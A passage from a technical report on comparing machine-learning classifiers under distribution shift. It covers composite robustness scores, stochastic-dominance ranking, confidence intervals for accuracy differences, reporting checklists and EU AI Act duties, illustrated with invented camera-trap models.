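where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A model that is always 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has an error of 0.2 and a calibration score of 0.6. The divisor of 0.5 is the error of a two-class model that is always certain and right half the time. With the 182 species in the camera-trap data, a model could be certain every time and right 10% of the time. Its calibration score on that data would then be −0.8, although the scale is supposed to run from 0 to 1.

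The detection score is the chance that a method rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the camera-trap models, the unfamiliar inputs included tissue slides, satellite images and random noise. These should be much easier to spot than a photograph from a new trap.

Corso and colleagues weight the five scores equally but note that the application should determine the weights. They average over shifts instead of using the worst result because they want the top models to do well on every shift, but using the worst result would serve that purpose better.

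Dividing by ID accuracy causes a more serious problem. A model D with 70% ID accuracy and 68%, 66% and 65% on the three shifts would have a shift score of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for C, even though C is more accurate on every test. The ID component partly offsets this, but not always by enough. Suppose two models both have 70% accuracy on every shift, 40% on adversarial examples, and the same calibration and detection scores, but the first has 80% ID accuracy and the second has 90%. The first three components add up to 2.18 for the first model and 2.12 for the second, so the composite ranks the first model higher even though it is worse on ID data and no better at anything else.

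Even a useless model can do well. On a task with two equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer with 50% confidence would get these scores, shown beside an invented set for B:

| | Always the same answer | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID performance | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Robustness to shifts | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial robustness | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | 0.50 | 0.80 |
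| Composite | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Using the accuracies themselves instead of ratios would remove the penalty for higher ID accuracy and lower the useless model's composite to 0.60.

Some differences that matter to users also can't be seen from the composite. Across the models, most pairs of components were only weakly related, with an R-squared below 0.2. Training on altered images and fine-tuning a pretrained model each raised the best composite by about 0.08 on average. Training on altered images helped calibration most. On the camera-trap data, fine-tuning stood out for robustness to shifts and detection of unfamiliar inputs, so a user who expects new camera locations has reason to care which method produced the gain.

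Some differences in calibration are also easy to remove. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before they become probabilities, which changes its confidence but none of its answers. It usually improved calibration, though less for the tissue slides. Developers should apply it to every candidate before comparing composites, or they may reject a model for a fault they could have corrected in minutes. Corso and colleagues present the score as one tool among several, because averaging loses detail.

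### Comparing models without fixed weights

Accuracy and running time have no common unit, so any weights for them are partly arbitrary. The Pareto front needs no weights but may leave every model in the running. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, propose a rule between these two extremes. It works as follows:

1. Record each model's scores on all the criteria, for every dataset.
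2. Consider every utility function $u$ that turns a list of scores into a single value and is consistent with what the user knows. A list that is better on some criteria and worse on none must get a higher value. Where differences are meaningful, as with accuracy, larger improvements must also count for more.
3. Model $f$ dominates model $g$ if its expected utility is at least as high for every such function:

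$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(\Phi(f,T))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[u(\Phi(g,T))\big] \quad \text{for all admissible } u.$$

Here $T$ is a randomly drawn dataset and $\Phi(f,T)$ is the list of scores that $f$ gets on it.

The example with A, B and C has only one criterion, accuracy. Treat the three shifts as equally likely datasets, and suppose first that the user knows only that higher accuracy is better. The rule then amounts to sorting each model's scores and comparing them in order:

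| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% | 76% | 80% |
| Model B | 60% | 84% | 88% |
| Model C | 70% | 73% | 75% |

B dominates A, but neither B nor C dominates the other, because C's lowest score is higher than B's while B's middle and highest scores are higher than C's. If the user also decides that a point of accuracy is worth the same at any level, only the mean matters, and B dominates C too.

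In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (2024), Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues extend the rule to whole benchmarks. Their GSD-front contains every model that no other strictly dominates. They prove that it is never larger than the Pareto front, and give an example with accuracy and training time in which it is smaller:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
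|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Third classifier | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Each classifier is better on two datasets, so both are on the Pareto front. But the third classifier's results, read from right to left, all equal or exceed the second's read from left to right, and 0.99 is higher than 0.96. If the next dataset is a random draw from the same population, the third classifier is the better choice. The second is still better for a user whose data resemble dataset 4, where it scores 0.96 against the third's 0.75. The rule therefore works without weights on the criteria, but the user still has to know which shifts are likely.

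The GSD-front can narrow the choice considerably in practice. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues compared seven standard classifiers on 80 OpenML datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. All seven were on the Pareto front, but only three were on the GSD-front: random forests, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The GSD-front excluded boosted trees because single decision trees dominated them on the three criteria together, so the result is not a reliable guide for a user who cares only about accuracy.

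They also tested a new classifier against five established ones on 62 datasets. The criteria were ordinary accuracy and accuracy after randomly altering 20% of the features or labels. They could not rule out that one of the older classifiers dominated the new one, so the evidence for adopting the new one was insufficient, though this doesn't prove it is worse. They recommend the method mainly for this kind of check, since it often leaves more than one model to choose from.

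Adding a third model cannot change whether one model dominates another, which avoids the main fault of mean ranks. But dominance requires scores that are comparable across datasets, and its statistical tests assume that the datasets are a random sample of those the user cares about. In one OpenML comparison, the conclusion would have held even if seven of the 80 datasets had come from a different population, but three hand-picked shifts are too few to provide that safeguard.

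### A single number or a full table

The best argument for a single number is that people have to choose. A developer with hundreds of checkpoints can't study a table for each one, and an automatic search needs a score to maximize. A table also makes it easy to quote results selectively. The makers of A, B and C could each claim to have the best model, A's by quoting ID accuracy, B's by quoting the mean and C's by quoting the worst case. Fixing a rule before anyone sees the results prevents this.

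The main argument against a published composite is that it applies one set of weights to everyone. A user who will mostly encounter the third shift needs C, but can't tell this from a list of means with B at the top. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers first state what they want to infer from a score and then check the conditions for that inference. B's mean of 77.3% estimates its accuracy on an equal mix of the three shifts, provided that each test set represents its shift well, but it is not evidence that B is more reliable than C in general.

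Both arguments can be right, because each decision needs a single ranking but different users can need different rankings. Users can apply their own weights to the separate scores and check how far the weights would have to move to change the choice. If the third shift will make up about 20% of use, expected accuracy is 80.8% for B and 73.2% for C, and the shift's true share would have to be far higher for C to be more accurate. At 50%, the expected accuracies are 73% and 72%. Misjudging the mix would then lose little accuracy on average, and the user could reasonably choose C for its higher worst-case accuracy.

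## What should a published model comparison contain?

Readers of a model comparison will use the models on their own data, so they need enough detail to judge which results apply to them. The table lists what a comparison should report, along with evidence from earlier studies of what can go wrong when these details are missing.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| In-distribution (ID) accuracy and accuracy on every shifted test set | Readers can calculate drops, ratios and weighted means from these, but can't recover them from a composite score |
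| Accuracy and number of examples for each known group | Koh and colleagues' satellite model had 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa |
| Effective robustness, with the baseline models named | CLIP's 11-point advantage over ImageNet models disappeared when Shi and colleagues changed the baseline |
| How researchers collected each shifted set, and how it differs from the training data | Three reasonable ways of choosing new ImageNet photographs gave average accuracies about 14 points apart |
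| Known training data, including pretraining | CLIP's accuracy on drawings and other renditions fell by more than half when it trained without them |
| The selection rule, and any use of the test domains | IRM's oracle result was 3.7 points above plain training's ordinary result, but 1.8 points below its oracle result |
| Spread over random seeds | Copies of one network that differ only in their seed can be about 11 points apart on pixelated images |

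The raw accuracies matter most. Publishing each model's answer to every test example is better still, since readers can then calculate results for groups the comparison didn't cover. Effective robustness is the easiest item to leave out, because it matters mainly to researchers and calculating it requires many baseline models.

The description of a shifted test set should include who checked the labels and, if possible, how well people do on it. Taori and colleagues used natural test sets that people had thoroughly reviewed for wrong labels. They also cite an experiment in which people were about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, so the models' lower accuracy on ImageNetV2 does not mean its images are impossible to classify.

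### How large a lead has to be

If a model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent examples, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. One of the video test sets used by Taori and colleagues has 1,109 images. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on a set of that size is 1.3 points and the interval extends about 2.5 points either way. If a second model scores 74% on a separate sample of the same size, the difference between the two has a standard error of 1.8 points. The one-point lead is then uncertain by 3.6 points either way.

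Testing both models on the same images gives a more precise comparison. Suppose both are right on 771 of the 1,109 images, only the first is right on 61, only the second on 50, and neither on 227. The first model's lead of 11 images depends entirely on the 111 that only one model got right. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only the first and only the second model got right, the standard error of the difference is

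$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which is 0.95 points here. The interval for the lead now runs from −0.9 to +2.9 points, about half as wide as before, though it still includes zero. Pairing helps because an unusually easy or hard sample affects both models in much the same way. For a one-point lead to be distinguishable from zero, the developer would need about 3,800 images with pairing and 14,400 without it.

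Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for language models too, and suggests reporting each difference with its confidence interval. Language models add another source of variation because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the smallest difference detectable on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. It is about 11 points with an unpaired comparison and about 8 with a paired one. Averaging scores over repeated answers to each problem lowers the paired figure to between 2 and 4 points.

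These formulas assume that the examples are independent, but photographs from one camera trap or patches from one tissue slide are not. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each group of related examples. The clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, a test with the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions per passage. If each group has $m$ examples whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the estimated accuracy is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten slides, 1,000 patches per slide and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 patches give about as much precision as 99 independent ones. At 75% accuracy, the interval would extend 8.5 points either way, instead of the 0.85 points calculated by assuming independence.

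Only some locations produce long bursts of nearly identical photographs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that Miller's estimate remains valid when correlation varies between locations in this way, whereas a common alternative assumes the same correlation in every group.

With many models, some apparent differences will be due to chance. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about two of those pairs would appear to differ. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that leaderboards without standard errors or intervals present every difference as meaningful.

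### Examples, seeds and shifts

A confidence interval based on test examples covers only one of three kinds of variation:

| Question | What varies | What makes the answer more certain |
|---|---|---|
| Would these two trained models keep their order on other examples from the same source? | The test examples | More examples |
| Would the two training methods keep their order if someone trained the models again? | The random seed | More training runs |
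| Would the models keep their order at another hospital or in another year? | The shift | More hospitals or years |

Repeated runs can't replace a larger test set. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model gave the same answers on every run, the two-question lead would mean little, because each model's score would typically vary by about five with a different set of questions. Similarly, a million images from one hospital would not show how much the models' results vary between hospitals.

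Someone choosing between two finished models needs the first and third answers. The second matters to a developer who plans to train a new model with the winning method. That developer should compare averages over several runs.

### A filled-in report

Heron and Kestrel are two invented classifiers that name the animal in a camera-trap photograph. A short report on them could begin with this background:

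| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training data | For both, ImageNet and then 200,000 photographs from 150 locations in two Kenyan parks, 2019 to 2023 |
| Selection rule | Highest accuracy on held-out photographs from the training locations; neither team used the shifted sets |
| New locations | 5,000 photographs from 40 other locations in the same parks, drawn at random; same make of camera |
| Later year | 5,000 photographs from 2025, at 60 of the training locations |
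| New camera | 1,200 photographs from 30 cameras of another make, at training locations |
| Labels | Two ecologists labelled every photograph and discarded those on which they disagreed |
| Baseline | 20 networks with the same training data, named in an appendix |

The intervals in the results are paired and allow for correlation within each location, except in the last row, where they cover only variation between seeds.

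| Test | Heron | Kestrel | Kestrel's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training locations (ID), 8,000 photographs | 91.0% | 89.5% | −1.5 (−2.3 to −0.7) |
| New locations | 74.0% | 78.0% | +4.0 (+2.1 to +5.9) |
| New locations at night (worst group), 1,500 photographs | 61.0% | 60.0% | −1.0 (−4.8 to +2.8) |
| Later year | 82.0% | 82.5% | +0.5 (−1.3 to +2.3) |
| New camera | 66.0% | 67.0% | +1.0 (−3.2 to +5.2) |
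| Effective robustness at new locations, in points | −0.5 | +6.8 | |
| New locations, mean of five training runs (standard deviation) | 74.3% (1.2) | 77.2% (1.5) | +2.9 (+0.9 to +4.9) |

The report supports the conclusion "At new locations in these two parks, Kestrel names about four more animals correctly per hundred photographs than Heron, but we found no advantage at night." It doesn't support the broader claim that Kestrel is more robust to distribution shift than Heron, because Kestrel has a clear lead on only one of the three shifts. Its average lead is 1.8 points. If the three shifts were a random sample of those a user might meet, the 95% interval for that average would run from −2.9 to +6.5, and it is wide mainly because there are only three shifts. A park that plans to keep its cameras where they are has no clear reason to prefer Kestrel, which did worse than Heron on the ID photographs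 and about the same in the later year.

### What existing guidelines and laws require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives medical researchers a 27-item checklist for reporting studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. It replaces a 2015 version. Under the checklist, researchers should report how the test data differ from the development data, for example in the type of clinic, the rules for including patients or the predicted outcome. They should also compare how important predictors are distributed in the two datasets.

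The checklist covers how to report a study, not how to test a model, so a study that tests a model only at the hospital where it was trained can follow every item. Collins and colleagues do caution that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

Model cards are short documents that accompany a model and describe its performance under various conditions. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them and, as Taori and colleagues note, focused on differences between demographic groups. The same format could easily cover new locations, years and cameras.

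Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in their operating environment. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy and robustness buyers can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to account for the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use, as far as that use requires. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must describe the test data, the metrics and the accuracy for specific groups of people.

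| Item | TRIPOD+AI | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data from another source | Only if the study tested it | No explicit requirement |
| Differences between training and test data | Yes | Main characteristics of each |
| Results for groups | Key subgroups | Yes in the technical documentation; in the instructions "when appropriate" |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | Not mentioned |
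| Variation between sites | If examined | Only as a circumstance that may affect accuracy |
| How developers chose the model | Model-building steps and hyperparameter tuning | Development methods and key design choices |
| Variation between seeds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of these articles mentions distribution shift by name or requires a comparison with other models. The duty to disclose "foreseeable" circumstances could still matter a great deal, because a company that sells a tissue classifier can hardly call a loss of accuracy at new hospitals unforeseeable when researchers have published examples of it. But the company could arguably comply by describing the risk without measuring it. Article 15 also does not specify how to measure robustness, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

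These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A buyer in December 2026 therefore can't rely on these duties to get results on shifted data and should ask for those results in the contract.

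### Cost

Testing a finished model on another dataset is usually cheap once the labels exist. To measure one model's lead over another, a developer needs labels only for the images on which the two disagree, because images on which they agree don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 15% of 5,000 photographs, 750 labels are enough. Estimating each model's accuracy also requires labels for a random sample of the remaining photographs. Miller recommends calculating beforehand whether a test is large enough to detect the difference of interest, to avoid spending money on one that is too small.

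Training a model five times takes about five times as much compute as training it once. Developers of large models can repeat only the fine-tuning, as D'Amour and colleagues did, and state that the spread doesn't include variation from pretraining. To measure effective robustness on ImageNet, researchers can use the models and results that Taori and colleagues released instead of training their own baselines. The EU regulation also lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", supply the technical documentation on a simplified form.

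### Wear on public test sets

Developers can tune their models to a public shifted test set, which makes its results less informative. Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good variants of a model on the 1,109 images and publishes the best score. If the difference between any two variants has a standard error of 0.95 points, as in the paired example, the best score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. With 10,000 images, it would be about 0.6 points too high. Many shifted sets are small, so they are more vulnerable to this than the main ImageNet test set.

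Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that reusing a test set doesn't always invalidate the results but can make the error bounds much wider, so a reliable conclusion may need more examples. After about a decade of reuse, ImageNet models kept their ranking when Recht and colleagues tested them on new photographs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that rankings on small shifted test sets would hold as well. Developers who reuse a shifted set could also learn something that helps only with that shift, such as how to handle one hospital's staining, and a larger test set from the same hospital would not reveal this.

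A report should state how many versions of each model the developers tested on each shifted test set. It should also include results on at least one test set they had not used before, such as photographs taken after they finished the models. Keeping a test set private protects it for longer but prevents readers from checking its labels.

### Length

A full report on many shifts and groups could be too long for most readers. Collins and colleagues address this with a separate 13-item checklist for abstracts, which includes confidence intervals, and let authors move details to supplementary material. The two tables on Heron and Kestrel fit on a page, and individual predictions and per-species results could go in a data file.

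The necessary length also depends on what the authors want to conclude. After checking the conditions for a conclusion, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing it to fit the evidence, a step they take from the theory of psychological testing. A broader conclusion needs stronger conditions and so more evidence. Applied to Kestrel, their approach gives:

| Conclusion | What it requires | Evidence in the report |
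|---|---|---|
| Kestrel is more accurate at other new locations in these parks | A large enough random sample of locations, not used for tuning | Yes |
| Kestrel is also more accurate at new locations in other parks | Similar results across different parks | None from other parks |
| These parks should switch to Kestrel | Accuracy that reflects what the parks need, and no harmful side effects | Partial, because the report doesn't say how costly mistakes at night are |

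Freiesleben and Zezulka advise researchers to concentrate on the weakest of the conditions a conclusion depends on, because the failure of any one can invalidate the whole conclusion. For a buyer in Tanzania, the weakest condition is that results carry over between parks, so photographs from several Tanzanian parks would be more useful than a longer account of the Kenyan tests.
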